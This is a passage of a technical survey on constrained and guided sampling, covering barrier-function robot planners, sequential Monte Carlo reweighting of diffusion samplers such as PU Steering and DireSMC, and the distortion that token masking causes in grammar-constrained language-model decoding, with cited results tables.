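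*SafeFlowMatcher* (Yang, Jang and Han, 2025) guarantees that waypoints reach safety within a fixed time. It uses flow matching, a relative of diffusion in which the model learns a velocity that carries noise to data along a deterministic path. Its inequality replaces α with a term of size ε·|b − δ|^ρ, where δ is a safety margin and ρ is less than 1. If ρ = 1/2 and b starts 1 below the margin, the waypoint reaches safety by time 2/ε. Sampling lasts one unit of time, so with ε = 4 the waypoint is safe by the halfway point. The guarantee still requires small steps and a feasible correction at each one. *Safe Flow Matching* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2025) also combines barrier functions with flow matching, and tests them on a robot arm with seven joints.

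### Valid waypoints, unusable paths

These barriers apply to each waypoint separately, but a robot has to travel between waypoints. If some waypoints get stuck at the edge of an obstacle while their neighbours move on, the path develops a large gap, known as a local trap. Two variants of SafeDiffuser try to prevent this. One relaxes the barrier inequality early in sampling, and the other starts with an easier constraint and tightens it. SafeFlowMatcher instead generates a whole path without the constraint and then corrects it. Yang and colleagues compared the methods over 100 trials in a maze with two added obstacles.

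| Method | Lowest barrier value | Paths with a trap | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuser (no constraint) | −0.825 | 0% | 1.57 |
| SafeDiffuser, basic | 0.010 | 100% | 1.44 |
| SafeDiffuser, relaxed | 0.010 | 72% | 1.44 |
| SafeDiffuser, tightening | −0.003 | 69% | 1.51 |
| SafeFlowMatcher | 0.010 | 0% | 1.63 |

Basic SafeDiffuser kept every waypoint safe, yet every path had a trap. The guarantee held but was inadequate because the formula did not require the path to be continuous. SafeFlowMatcher was faster, taking 0.023 seconds per path in a version with four correction steps, compared with 1.208 seconds for SafeDiffuser.

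Barrier methods that intervene only when necessary also tend to produce paths that run close to obstacles. In *AegisFlow*, Liu, Zhang and You (2026) add a cost that grows to infinity at the boundary and try to minimize the total cost over the sampling process. They prove that the optimal solution stays inside the safe region if it starts there and some smoothness conditions hold. Their algorithm only approximates this solution, and they note that the guarantee does not cover the approximation. In their maze tests, the algorithm's lowest barrier value was 0.049, compared with 0.020 for SafeFlowMatcher. In a robot-arm test, 98 of 100 runs were safe.

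### Constraining only the final path

A valid path with noise added may well cross an obstacle, so there is no reason to require noisy samples to be valid. Giaretta, Li and Azizan (2026) argue in *DiRecT* that this requirement distorts sampling. At each step, their method predicts the clean path, finds the nearest valid path to that prediction, and shifts the noisy sample by the difference between the two, scaled to the noise level. The last step returns the valid path itself. The output is therefore valid if the last optimization finds a valid path, the same guarantee a single final projection gives. The earlier shifts only make the last correction smaller.

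Giaretta and colleagues tested the methods in a maze with two arrangements of added obstacles, running 100 trials of each. Each table cell gives the result for the broad arrangement, then the narrow one.

| Method | Runs without a collision | Task score | Seconds per path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuser (no constraint) | 0%, 0% | 1.60, 1.60 | 0.3, 0.3 |
| Projection at every step | 22%, 78% | 1.12, 0.16 | 46, 113 |
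| SafeDiffuser | 4%, 0% | 1.19, 0.74 | 149, 510 |
| DiRecT | 97%, 94% | 1.50, 1.62 | 18, 98 |

The collision figures are for the simulated robot's actual motion, which can differ from the planned motion. To reduce this difference, the researchers also required each plan to fit an approximate model of the robot's dynamics. This made the optimization harder and probably explains part of the gap between these results and those in the earlier papers.

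Simsir and colleagues ran their own versions of these methods on a robot arm that replans after every move. On a cluttered course, the arm reached the goal without a violation in 46% of trials with projection, 28% with DiRecT and 16% with SafeDiffuser. Each plan covered only eight steps, too few to get past the obstacles, so successive corrections could send the arm around different sides of an obstacle. A particle method that carries many candidate plans from one move to the next succeeded in 99% of trials, so the course was solvable.

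### Constraints that hold on average

In *Constrained Diffusers for Safe Planning and Control*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues start from a target distribution instead of a correction. Among distributions for which the average of a violation function g is at most zero, they seek the one closest to the model p in KL divergence. Their primal-dual method adds −λ∇g to the score and raises the multiplier λ while the average violation is positive. For a fixed λ, the target is the tilted distribution proportional to p(x)·exp(−λ·g(x)). They prove that, under conditions that include an accurate score, the updates converge to a locally optimal solution as the number of steps goes to infinity.

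A distribution can satisfy a constraint on average even when many of its samples violate it. In the normal example, let g(x) = 1 − x, so that the mean of x must be at least 1. The closest distribution that meets this constraint is a normal with mean 1 and variance 1, and half of its samples fall below 1.

Zhang and colleagues note that replacing g with its positive part, max(0, g), makes the requirement apply to every sample. The solution is then exactly the constrained distribution, but no finite λ reaches it. In the example, about 7% of samples still break the rule at λ = 20 and 0.15% at λ = 1,000. The convergence theorem does not cover this case, because it describes convergence to a solution with a finite multiplier.

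Even so, the approximate method can be safer in practice than an exact correction. In one experiment, a simulated swimming robot had to keep one joint's speed within a limit. A separate network chose the actions to follow each plan.

| Method | Violations in the plan | Violations in use | Reward | Seconds per denoising step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuser (no constraint) | 8.38 | 1.12 | 57 | 0.003 |
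| SafeDiffuser | 0 | 0.65 | 60 | 0.930 |
| Projection | 0 | 0.61 | 59 | 0.905 |
| Primal-dual | 0.17 | 0.02 | 86 | 0.003 |

When carried out, the perfectly valid plans led to about thirty times as many violations as the primal-dual plans. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to how closely the primal-dual plans resemble the expert movements the network was trained on. Staying near the model's distribution can therefore matter for safety, even when nobody needs the samples to appear in the right proportions.

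### When is validity enough?

A robot that needs one collision-free path does not need a sampler that produces left-hand and right-hand routes in the right proportions. A path on the boundary is acceptable if the constraint formula includes a margin and the robot can follow the path. The planner can check the finished path, including the segments between waypoints, and try again if it fails. But an engineer who uses samples to estimate the typical strength of materials with a given porosity needs them to be both valid and in the right proportions.

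None of these methods transfers directly to a harm that no equation defines, such as nudity, because they all require a measure of the violation and a direction in which to correct it. A trained classifier could supply both, but the guarantee would then apply only to the classifier's label. Projection would also seek the smallest change that flips the label, which might be barely visible and leave the nudity in place. *Safety-Guided Flow*, by Kim and colleagues, applies barrier analysis to images but has to rely on distance from unsafe examples instead. In text, token masking is a closer counterpart to these methods.

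## How does sequential Monte Carlo correct a guided diffusion sampler?

Guidance and projection steer a diffusion sampler towards permitted outputs, but they also change the proportions among those outputs. Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) keeps the steering and corrects the proportions with weights. It runs many partial samples, called particles, in parallel. At each step it weights each particle by comparing the steered move with the unmodified model's step, then copies particles with high weights and drops those with low weights. As the number of particles grows, the output approaches the tilted or constrained distribution even if the guidance is poor. Poor guidance raises the number of particles required, sometimes to an impractical level.

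### Propose, weight, resample

An SMC run begins with M draws of pure noise, all with equal weight. It then repeats three operations at each noise level:

1. Propose: move each particle from x to a less noisy point x′, drawn from a proposal q(x′ | x). This is usually a guided diffusion step.
2. Weight: multiply the particle's weight by p(x′ | x)/q(x′ | x) · G′(x′)/G(x). Here p(x′ | x) is the unmodified model's step, and G and G′ are intermediate preference functions, which estimate how promising a noisy sample is at the current and the next noise level.
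3. Resample: draw M new particles from the old ones, with replacement and in proportion to their weights, then make all the weights equal again.

To derive the weight, suppose the particles at the current noise level represent the model's noisy distribution p(x) multiplied by G(x). The proposal then produces each pair (x, x′) in proportion to p(x)·G(x)·q(x′ | x). The correct proportion for the next level is p(x)·p(x′ | x)·G′(x′), because summing this over x gives p(x′)·G′(x′). The weight is the correct proportion divided by the actual one, so the density p(x), which nobody can compute for a noisy image, cancels.

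Most samplers use Gaussians of the same width for the model's step and the guided step, so the ratio of their densities is easy to compute. Suppose the model's step has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, guidance moves the mean to 1, and the sampler draws 1.5 from this guided proposal. The model's density at 1.5 is 0.37 times the proposal's, which lowers the particle's weight because the model was less likely to make that move. If the preference function rises from 0.2 to 0.6 in the same step, the second ratio is 3, and the weight grows overall by a factor of about 1.1.

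### Why the intermediate functions cancel

The intermediate functions are only estimates, but they do not affect the final target. Take a run with three steps, whose functions are 1 for pure noise, then G₁, G₂ and finally the real preference G. The preference ratios multiply to

G₁/1 · G₂/G₁ · G/G₂ = G.

Multiplying the probability of proposing a path by the other ratios, p(x′ | x)/q(x′ | x), gives the model's probability of that path. A path's total weight times its probability under the proposal is therefore the model's probability of the path times G of the finished output. Summing this product over all paths that lead to the same output x gives p(x)·G(x), the tilted distribution before rescaling. This holds for any proposal that can reach every output the target allows. Resampling preserves the result on average because it copies particles in proportion to their weights.

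The intermediate functions affect which particles survive resampling, and therefore how many the run needs. In the ideal case, G at every level is the completion probability h and the proposal is Doob's h-transform. The weight factor is then exactly 1 at each step, apart from a correction for the starting noise, and one particle is almost enough. If the proposal is poor and there is only one particle, resampling can't correct it, and the run returns an ordinary guided sample.

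### Effective sample size

When the weights are unequal, the particles with low weights contribute little to the result. The usual measure of this is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw². Four particles with weights 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 have an effective sample size of 1/(0.49 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01), or about 1.9. Equal weights would give 4, and a single particle with all the weight would give 1. A run is called degenerate when a few particles hold nearly all the weight.

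Resampling adds randomness, so most implementations resample only when the effective sample size falls below a threshold, such as half of M. But a high effective sample size doesn't guarantee that the particles are diverse. Resampling makes all the weights equal, which restores the effective sample size to M even if every particle is now a copy of the same one.

### Methods differ in their proposals and weights

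Wu, Trippe and colleagues introduced the Twisted Diffusion Sampler in 2023. *Multilevel and Sequential Monte Carlo for Training-Free Diffusion Guidance* (Gleich and Schmidler, 2026) describes it as diffusion posterior sampling with weights. The sampler applies the condition to the predicted clean image in both its proposal and its intermediate function. Feynman–Kac steering, which Singhal, Horvitz and colleagues published in 2025, usually draws proposals from the unmodified model and weights particles by a reward for the predicted clean image. It needs no gradients, so the reward can be any program that returns a number.

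Feynman–Kac correctors, published the same year by Skreta, Akhound-Sadegh and colleagues, can correct classifier-free guidance. At strength γ, the intermediate targets are the noisy distributions that guidance is often assumed to follow. With small steps, a particle's weight grows fastest where the conditional and unconditional scores differ most, and it exactly cancels the factor by which Jiang and Ma found that the output of deterministic guidance differs from the tilted distribution. The corrected particles therefore follow the tilted distribution.

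| Method | Usual proposal | Intermediate function |
|---|---|---|
| Twisted Diffusion Sampler | Guided by the predicted clean image | Probability of the condition given the predicted clean image |
| Feynman–Kac steering | Unmodified model | Exponential of a reward for the predicted clean image |
| Feynman–Kac correctors | Classifier-free guidance at strength γ | p(y \| x)^γ for the noisy image, tracked through the two scores |

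The first two methods inherit the errors that diffusion posterior sampling makes at high noise. In an example by Gleich and Schmidler, the data lie in eight clusters around a ring, but the predicted clean image falls in the empty centre. By the cancellation argument, this error does not change the final target. But the sampler keeps and drops particles based on inaccurate predictions until the noise is nearly gone, when the weights suddenly diverge and the effective sample size collapses. Wu and colleagues themselves reported such a collapse on two sets of small images, MNIST and CIFAR-10.

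Gleich and Schmidler instead estimate h by running trial completions from each noisy particle and averaging how well the results meet the condition. The estimate is correct on average, but guiding one particle with m trials and T steps takes on the order of m·T² calculations. To reduce this number, they run many crude completions that take a few large steps, plus a few pairs of crude and fine completions that share the same noise. They use the pairs to estimate the average error of the crude completions.

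A comparison on a common target suggests that the choice of proposal matters. In *Specificity-Aware Diffusion Steering via Variance-Reduced Sequential Monte Carlo*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) aim for images that are much more likely under a wanted prompt than under an unwanted one, and they score images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 by how much better they match the wanted prompt. Their own method, which chooses the proposal that keeps the weights most equal at each step, scored 0.1666, compared with 0.1555 for Feynman–Kac correctors, 0.1465 for ordinary negative prompting and 0.1411 for Feynman–Kac steering. The test had only ten prompt pairs, and the researchers tuned every method for this score. The difference was clearer for the prompt "medieval feast", where SMC without the optimized proposal produced severely degraded pictures. However, the optimized version computes its weights from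 an approximation, so it would not be exact even with unlimited particles.

### PU Steering: weights for a safety term

Takagi and Sugiyama (2026), in *Asymptotically Exact Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models via Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, apply SMC to the task of avoiding unwanted content. Their method, PU Steering, samples from

p(x) · (1 − p(c | x))^λ,

rescaled to sum to one, where p(c | x) is the probability that output x shows the unwanted content c. At λ = 0 this is the original model, and at λ = 1 it is the model's distribution given that c is absent. An image with a 50% chance of showing c keeps half its weight at λ = 1 and a quarter at λ = 2, while an image with a 1% chance keeps nearly all of it in both cases. If c is so clear-cut that p(c | x) is always 0 or 1, every positive λ gives the constrained distribution.

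The method requires an estimate of p(c | x), but the user has labelled examples only of unwanted content. Positive-unlabeled (PU) learning also uses the model's ordinary outputs, which include both unwanted and acceptable content. Let π be the unwanted share of these outputs. Training a classifier requires the acceptable outputs' contribution to the average loss on ordinary outputs, which PU learning calculates by subtraction. Suppose π is 0.1 and, when every output is labelled "acceptable", a draft classifier has an average loss of 0.3 on ordinary outputs and 2.1 on the unwanted examples. The acceptable outputs then contribute 0.3 − 0.1 × 2.1 = 0.09. The subtraction is exact on average if the value of π is right.

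PU Steering trains this classifier while it generates, using its own particles as the unlabeled data. Steering changes the distribution of the particles, so each one has a second weight, the running product of the ratios p(x′ | x)/q(x′ | x) without the preference function. This weight makes the particles representative of the unmodified model again and takes almost no extra computation. The unwanted examples are reference images with noise added. If the user has a prompt for the unwanted content instead of reference images, the same particles serve as the unwanted examples, with a third weight that makes them representative of the model under that prompt.

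At each noise level, the algorithm moves the particles, updates the second weight, and retrains the classifier for a few steps on the predicted clean images. It then updates the main weight with the new classifier and resamples if the effective sample size is low. Any existing negative guidance method can supply the proposal, including the safe denoiser, Dynamic Negative Guidance and Safe Latent Diffusion. With a tuned guidance strength, none of these methods samples from a stated distribution, but with exact weights the strength no longer changes the target.

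### What the exactness theorem promises

Takagi and Sugiyama prove that the weighted particles converge to the target as the numbers of particles and unwanted examples go to infinity. The target is defined relative to the pretrained model's own sampler, so the theorem requires neither an exact score function nor infinitely small steps. The theorem holds for every λ ≥ 0. Because the intermediate functions cancel, only the final classifier has to be accurate.

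The proof covers a slightly modified algorithm that trains the classifier on a separate set of particles and mixes some unmodified model steps into the proposal so that no weight can become extreme. The proof also requires the set of possible classifiers to contain the true p(c | x). In the version with reference images, the images must be independent draws from the unwanted part of the model's own distribution. Photographs from another source do not meet this condition, nor does a collection that omits some kinds of the harm.

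The theorem assumes that, for some fixed δ above zero, p(c | x) lies between δ and 1 − δ for essentially every output. This matters especially for safety because it excludes hard rules, under which p(c | x) is 0 or 1, and leaves every output some weight in the target, however clearly it shows the unwanted content. The theorem therefore guarantees that the sampler's distribution approaches the target as computation increases, but it does not guarantee that each output is valid. It also gives no error bound for 128 particles or any other finite number.

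### How well PU Steering works

The first test used a known distribution so that the right answer could be computed. The distribution had twelve Gaussian clusters in three dimensions, and the task was to avoid three of the clusters, which together made up a quarter of the probability. The table gives averages over 50 random layouts, with 1,024 samples each. The last column is the 2-Wasserstein distance.

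| Method | Average probability of an avoided cluster | Distance from the target |
|---|---|---|
| True conditional score | 1.2% | 1.5 |
| No guidance | 25.3% | 3.6 |
| Constant negative guidance, strength 0.5 | 6.8% | 9.7 |
| Constant negative guidance, strength 1 | 1.8% | 20.5 |
| Dynamic Negative Guidance, strength 1 | 5.2% | 1.6 |
| Dynamic Negative Guidance, strength 2 | 1.5% | 3.5 |
| PU Steering | 1.2% | 1.8 |

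PU Steering avoided the unwanted clusters as well as a sampler with the true conditional score, and kept all nine other clusters. Constant guidance at strength 1 avoided the unwanted clusters nearly as well, but concentrated its samples in a few clusters. Dynamic Negative Guidance at strength 1 came slightly closer to the target than PU Steering, but left about four times as much probability in the avoided clusters. Running it with 2,000 steps instead of 100 reduced that probability from 5.3% to 2.0%.

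The classifier separated the two groups almost perfectly, but its gradient was poor throughout. The cosine similarity between its steering direction and the true one was only about 0.17, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Guidance alone would have followed this bad direction. SMC also uses the classifier's values, which were good, so it avoids much of the damage that Sahu and colleagues showed an inaccurate gradient can do.

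These runs did not meet all the conditions of the theorem. The classifier's value of π fell from 0.15 to about 0.02 during sampling, although the true share was 0.25. With unlimited data, a value of 0.02 would make the final estimates of p(c | x) about a twelfth of the true values, so the theorem's limit cannot explain the good result. The evaluation also ignored the weights that remained after the last resampling.

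The next test used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Takagi and Sugiyama removed either aeroplanes or all four vehicle classes, with 200 reference images per class, 128 particles and the safe denoiser as the proposal. At each strength of the safe denoiser, adding the classifier and resampling gave a better tradeoff between avoidance and image quality than the safe denoiser alone. It also kept the remaining classes closer to equal shares.

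The paper states that the theorem does not cover this test. Each image has 3,072 dimensions, which makes the ratio p(x′ | x)/q(x′ | x) vary so much that 128 particles could not maintain a large enough effective sample size. The researchers therefore set this ratio to 1 in the main weight. Without it, SMC reweights the safe denoiser's distribution instead of the model's, so any distortion from the safe denoiser stays in the output. The researchers also replaced the PU loss with an ordinary classification loss that treats the particles as acceptable examples.

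A last test was to avoid the style of Van Gogh in Stable Diffusion 1.4 pictures of a café terrace under a starry sky, a prompt that often produces that style. The reference set was the quarter of 8,192 generated pictures that a style detector scored as least like Van Gogh. With 128 particles, λ = 16 and Safe Latent Diffusion as the proposal, the sampler's pictures had an average detector score of 0.235 and an FID of 28.1 from the reference set. Applying the same filter to newly generated pictures gave a score of 0.238. PU Steering with 64 particles did worse on both measures, at 0.276 and 33.5.

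PU Steering had a lower FID here than Safe Latent Diffusion or Dynamic Negative Guidance at any strength tested. But λ = 16 is severe, since a picture with a 10% chance of showing the style keeps less than a fifth of its weight. The reference set also differs from the target at λ = 16, so the FID measures whether the pictures are sensible but is only weak evidence of convergence. None of the tests involved nudity, violence or adversarial prompts, so PU Steering has no results comparable to those that *Decoupled Safety Control* and others report for safety methods.

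### Which errors more particles remove

Increasing the number of particles, M, shrinks one part of the error in proportion to 1/√M, as Strasman and colleagues prove. It does not reduce the bias from the imperfect score, finite steps, approximate weights and a slightly wrong starting distribution. Each source of bias has its own remedy. For example, taking more steps reduces the step-size error. The bound on that error is proportional to the square root of the step size, so halving the bound takes four times as many steps.

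In a test on four Gaussian clusters with known scores, the error fell steadily as the number of particles, M, increased when the sampler used exact steps. With approximate steps, the error levelled off, and adding particles made the samples converge on the wrong distribution. Mistakes early in a run did less damage than later ones because the remaining steps partly corrected them.

The bound counts score errors along the paths that lead to the target. A model can be accurate on average and still have large score errors for the unusual outputs a user wants. For example, a stress test of a share portfolio depends on the model's accuracy on crashes, which are rare in the training data.

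Takagi and Sugiyama's limit has no such bias because the two papers define the target differently. Strasman and colleagues compare the samples with real data reweighted by the preference. If the user instead wants the model's own constrained distribution, errors from the score and the step size are part of the target, so they don't count as bias. Approximate weights still cause bias if they change the total weight of a finished output. Dropping the ratio p(x′ | x)/q(x′ | x), as in the CIFAR-10 test, changes that total, but using a crude intermediate function doesn't if the function cancels out.

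### Rare events

SMC can fail completely when the permitted outputs are rare and the weights come only at the end. If one output in a thousand passes the checker and a run has 64 particles, the chance that none passes is 0.999⁶⁴, or about 94%. All the weights are then zero, and the run has nothing to return. In about 97% of the remaining runs, exactly one particle passes, and resampling turns it into 64 identical outputs.

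Good intermediate functions divide the problem into stages. If each of three stages keeps one particle in ten, the overall pass rate is still 0.001, but the chance that any one stage eliminates all 64 particles is only about 0.1%, provided that the copies have spread out again since the previous stage. Such stages exist only if a noisy sample gives some indication of its outcome. In the one-way function example of Gupta and colleagues, a noisy sample gives no indication that a fast method could use.

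In *Steering Diffusion Models to Rare Events with Sequential Monte Carlo*, Subedi, Reichelt and colleagues (2026) build these stages for events defined by a threshold, such as an average temperature above some value. A hard threshold has no useful gradient, so their method, DireSMC, steers with a smooth curve that rises from 0 to 1 around the threshold. They evaluate this curve at the predicted clean sample and allow for the uncertainty of that prediction. At the end, they divide out the smooth curve and apply the hard threshold, which gives every sample outside the event a weight of zero. For these events, DireSMC therefore has a validity guarantee for any number of particles and a distributional guarantee as the number of particles goes to infinity.

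The average final weight also estimates the probability of the event, and Subedi and colleagues prove that this estimate is correct on average under any steering. That is a weak guarantee by itself, because in the example with 64 particles, the share that pass is also correct on average, even though it is zero in 94% of runs. The steering determines how much the estimate varies. Without resampling, the variance depends on how far the steered process is from Doob's h-transform.

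The test of DireSMC used a diffusion model that imitates a climate simulator. The target events were very hot and very dry July months in the region of the 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave. Each of 16 runs used 1,024 particles, and the reference values came from about ten million ordinary samples.

| Probability of the event | Average estimate, relative to the reference | Typical relative error of a run | Speed-up over ordinary sampling |
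|---|---|---|---|
| 3.14 × 10⁻³ | 0.97 | 7% | 9 times |
| 2.12 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.99 | 11% | 47 times |
| 1.39 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.04 | 8% | 1,413 times |

For the rarest event, 1,024 ordinary samples would contain 0.014 cases on average. DireSMC's error hardly grew as events became rarer, and the speed-ups are calculated after allowing for the fact that a steered sample takes several times as much computation as an ordinary one. This is much stronger evidence about rare events than Guo and colleagues' tests of a learned h, in which the conditions were fairly common. However, the steering relies on heat and humidity being graded quantities that a formula can compute. The estimates also apply to the sampler, not the climate. In a separate test on Gaussian clusters, the error from using a finite number of steps grew as the event became rarer.

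### Copies and lost variety

Resampling by drawing M particles independently with replacement reduces variety even when all M weights are equal and there is nothing to correct, because each particle has about a 37% chance of disappearing. Systematic resampling, which spaces the draws evenly, avoids this loss when the weights are equal. With unequal weights some loss is unavoidable, and after many rounds all the particles may descend from a few ancestors. Takagi and Sugiyama attribute the remaining gap between PU Steering and the true conditional score to clusters that received too many or too few particles in this way.

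Copies of an image made at high noise can still develop into different pictures, because each receives fresh noise at every later step, but copies made near the end are almost duplicates. PU Steering therefore stops resampling shortly before the end. The final samples are then not corrected for the last weights unless the user keeps those weights.

DireSMC separates the copies again with a few random moves after each resampling. Each move follows the score and the guidance, and the algorithm accepts or rejects it by a rule meant to leave the intermediate target unchanged. On the Gaussian clusters, this gave the most stable estimates with only 1.6% more network evaluations. The rule relies on the learned score, which becomes unreliable for this purpose at low noise, so Subedi and colleagues use the moves only at higher noise.

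### The cost of a valid sample

Gleich and Schmidler measure efficiency by the time needed to get at least one valid image. On CIFAR-10, their method took 23 seconds and produced an image of the requested class 95.6% of the time. Competing guidance methods took 13.7 seconds per run but needed five runs to reach a similar chance of success, so they took about three times as long in total.

That comparison assumes that the user always completes all five runs, but a user with a checker can stop at the first success. If four runs are too few to reach 95.6% and five are enough, each run succeeds between 46% and 54% of the time, so the expected time is between 25 and 30 seconds. The expected time for SMC is 24 seconds, which is only slightly better, although SMC may still give better proportions.

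SMC's efficiency also depends on how many outputs the user needs. A run with 128 particles requires at least 128 generations, even if the user wants only one picture. For a single picture, rejection sampling takes less compute whenever the pass rate ρ is above about 0.8%, as it is even for the adversarial nudity prompts. Its outputs are also independent, whereas the particles in one SMC run share ancestors. SMC is better when ρ is far below 1/M, or when the user wants a large batch and the particles remain distinct.

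## Does enforcing a constraint at every step give the right text distribution?

Tools that make a language model write valid JSON, SQL or program code usually block rule-breaking tokens at each step. This local masking takes much less computation than sequential Monte Carlo because it needs only one partial text, but it generally does not sample the constrained distribution because it does not account for the completion probability h. Masked diffusion language models can fill in a text in any order, so they need a more elaborate method. Even if that method samples each step exactly, it generally produces finished texts in the wrong proportions.

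### How masking works

The user first supplies a rule, such as a JSON schema, which lists an object's fields and the type of each value. Outlines, an open-source tool, turns the rule into a finite automaton. This machine has a fixed number of states, changes state as it reads each token, and accepts a text if it finishes in one of the designated states. XGrammar, another common tool, uses context-free grammars.

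At each step, the tool works out which tokens could still lead to a valid text. It sets the probability of every other token to zero and divides the remaining probabilities by their sum. It allows the end marker only if the text is already valid, so every text that reaches the end marker obeys the rule. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026) measured a slowdown of only 8% from this masking with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

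### The distribution that masking samples

Let the valid mass mₜ be the total probability that the model gives to the permitted tokens at step t. Masking divides the probability of each permitted token by mₜ. Multiplying over all n steps gives the probability of a valid text x:

q(x) = p(x) / (m₁ · m₂ · … · mₙ).

Exact conditioning divides the probability of every valid text by the same number, ρ. Masking divides it by a number that depends on the text, so a text becomes relatively more likely if the mask blocked a lot of probability at the steps that generated it.

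Dang and Song's paper gives an example in which a model writes three bits, all eight strings are equally likely, and the rule requires exactly one 1.

| Text | Model | Valid mass at steps 1, 2 and 3 | Masking | Constrained distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 001 | 1/8 | 1, 1, 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| 010 | 1/8 | 1, 1, 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| 100 | 1/8 | 1, 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

After an initial 1, the mask blocks half of the probability at each of the next two steps, which makes 100 twice as likely as either of the other strings. *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park et al.) identified this distortion.

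The distortion can be much larger in real code. *AdapTrack* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a programmer who wants the rank of a matrix in version 2.0 of PyTorch, a machine-learning library. That version no longer has the old function, `matrix_rank`, so the right choice is `linalg.matrix_rank`. It also has a function called `matrix_power`, which computes something else.

| Completion | Permitted | Model | With masking |
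|---|---|---|---|
| `matrix_rank` | No | 57.44% | 0% |
| `linalg.matrix_rank` | Yes | 19.21% | 20.12% |
| `matrix_power` | Yes | 0.20% | 57.70% |

The model starts with `matrix` about 60% of the time, which the mask permits because several existing functions start that way. After `matrix_`, the model gives 99.59% of its probability to `rank`, which the mask blocks. Valid tokens have only the remaining 0.41%, and dividing by that makes `matrix_power` about 240 times as likely. Smaller factors at other steps account for the rest of the increase. Exact conditioning would keep the right function nearly 100 times as likely as `matrix_power`.

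The distortion can also matter to someone who wants just one answer. In this example, a sampler that always took the most likely permitted token would return `matrix_power` every time.

### When masking is exact

Masking samples from the constrained distribution if h is equal across all permitted tokens at every step. This holds when the model answers a multiple-choice question with a single letter, because every permitted letter completes a valid answer.

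If the permitted tokens have nearly equal values of h, the error at that step is small. Let Γ be the largest of these values divided by the smallest. Alpay and Senturk prove that the total variation distance for a single step is at most √(½ · log Γ), which is 0.22 for Γ = 1.1. This bound is quite loose, since a direct calculation shows that the largest possible distance is (√Γ − 1)/(√Γ + 1), which is 0.024 for Γ = 1.1 and 0.82 for Γ = 100. Small errors can still add up over a long text.

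Rewriting the grammar does not reduce the error. Alpay and Senturk prove that any two grammars for the same set of texts permit the same tokens at every step, so masking samples from the same distribution with either one. The choice between them affects only the speed.

Simple rules can also cause large errors. In one test in *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic*, a model writes 30 independent bits, each of which is 1 with probability 0.7, and the rule allows at most fifteen 1s. With masking, the model keeps drawing 1s at the usual rate until it has used all fifteen, typically after about 21 bits, and then can only write zeros. Exact conditioning lowers the rate from the start, so the first bit is 1 only 48% of the time. The total variation distance between the two distributions is 0.909.

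### Measurements with Qwen3-8B

The same paper measured the error of masking with Qwen3-8B, using sets of permitted outputs small enough to list. One set contained strings of balanced brackets, at most 16 characters long and nested at most three deep. The others were small JSON languages with fixed formatting.

| Permitted outputs | Number | Total variation distance | Example of the distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
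| Balanced brackets | 988 | 0.996 | Empty string rare instead of almost certain |
| JSON: status | 3 | 0.188 | "error" in 27% of outputs instead of 9% |
| JSON: type and value | 4 | 0.421 | Type "b" in 44% instead of 2% |
| JSON: action and target | 18 | 0.174 | Shifts across several fields |
| JSON: method and path | 24 | 0.681 | A different path becomes the most likely |
| JSON: flag and code | 2,000 | 0.244 | One combination in 12% instead of 1% |

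The earlier test with trial completions started from a distance of only 0.418 on the same brackets because it used a toy language model. The toy model's permitted tokens led to a valid string almost half the time on average, so masking distorted the distribution less. The masked strings still averaged 5.9 characters instead of 2.8, about twice the correct length.

The distance of 0.996 in the bracket result for Qwen3-8B shows that masking almost completely misses the exact conditional distribution, but that distribution is useless here because it consists almost entirely of the empty string. In a later run, which calculated the probabilities exactly and gave a distance of 0.99995, the unmasked model produced a permitted string only about once in 70 million attempts. In nearly all of those cases it stopped immediately, and the empty string counts as balanced. Exact conditioning would therefore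 almost always return the empty string, whereas masking would return it only about once in 20,000 attempts. Someone who asked for brackets would probably prefer the masked output.

The JSON results are more relevant to ordinary use. A program that reads the model's status field would get "error" three times as often as the model's own probabilities imply. The result also held across prompts: with three different wordings for each of the four smallest JSON languages, the distance was never below 0.119. But these languages are much simpler than most real schemas, and the paper has no comparable measurement for JSON with free text, where nobody can list all the valid outputs.

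### Why speculative decoding keeps the error

Speculative decoding makes a language model faster without changing its distribution. A small draft model writes several tokens, and the large model checks them in a single pass. If the draft model gives a token v probability q(v) and the large model gives it p(v), the sampler accepts v with probability min(1, p(v)/q(v)). After a rejection, it draws a replacement token v with probability proportional to max(0, p(v) − q(v)).

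Suppose the draft model gives A and B probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, while the large model gives them 0.4 and 0.6. The sampler accepts a proposed A with probability 4/7, so it outputs A with probability 0.7 × 4/7 = 0.4. It always accepts a proposed B and replaces every rejected A with B, so it outputs B with probability 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6, and both probabilities match the large model's exactly.

To enforce a constraint, systems usually mask both models and then apply the same test. The test is still lossless, but its target is now the masked distribution, so the output has exactly the same error as masking. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* proves this for any speculative decoder that uses the constraint only through the mask. In 33 combinations of models and rules, the samples matched the predicted masked distribution to within 0.007. In a speed test on JSON schemas, speculative decoding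 raised the output from 34 to 87 tokens per second but did not correct the error.

The same accept-or-reject procedure samples the constrained distribution if the large model's probabilities are first reweighted by h. On the four smallest JSON languages, this reweighting cut the average distance from 0.350 to 0.017 and reduced the speed from 92 to 81 tokens per second. It relied on exact values of h, which can be computed for languages this small.

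The acceptance rule also affects whether the text distribution is right. An earlier version of the corrected sampler accepted a draft token only when it matched an independent draw from the target. That rule favours tokens with a high probability under the draft model, and it left an average distance of 0.088 even though h was exact.

### Running out of tokens

Masking guarantees that any finished text is valid, but the model may not finish. The mask permits a token if some valid completion exists, however long. A model writing JSON can therefore keep opening braces until it reaches its token limit with all of them still open.

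Dang and Song's team measured how often this matters. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write function calls within a 128-token limit and used masking as the proposal in sequential Monte Carlo.

| Method | JSON, 4 particles | JSON, 16 particles | Python-like, 4 particles | Python-like, 16 particles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary masking | 95.3% valid | 95.4% valid | 98.1% valid | 99.2% valid |
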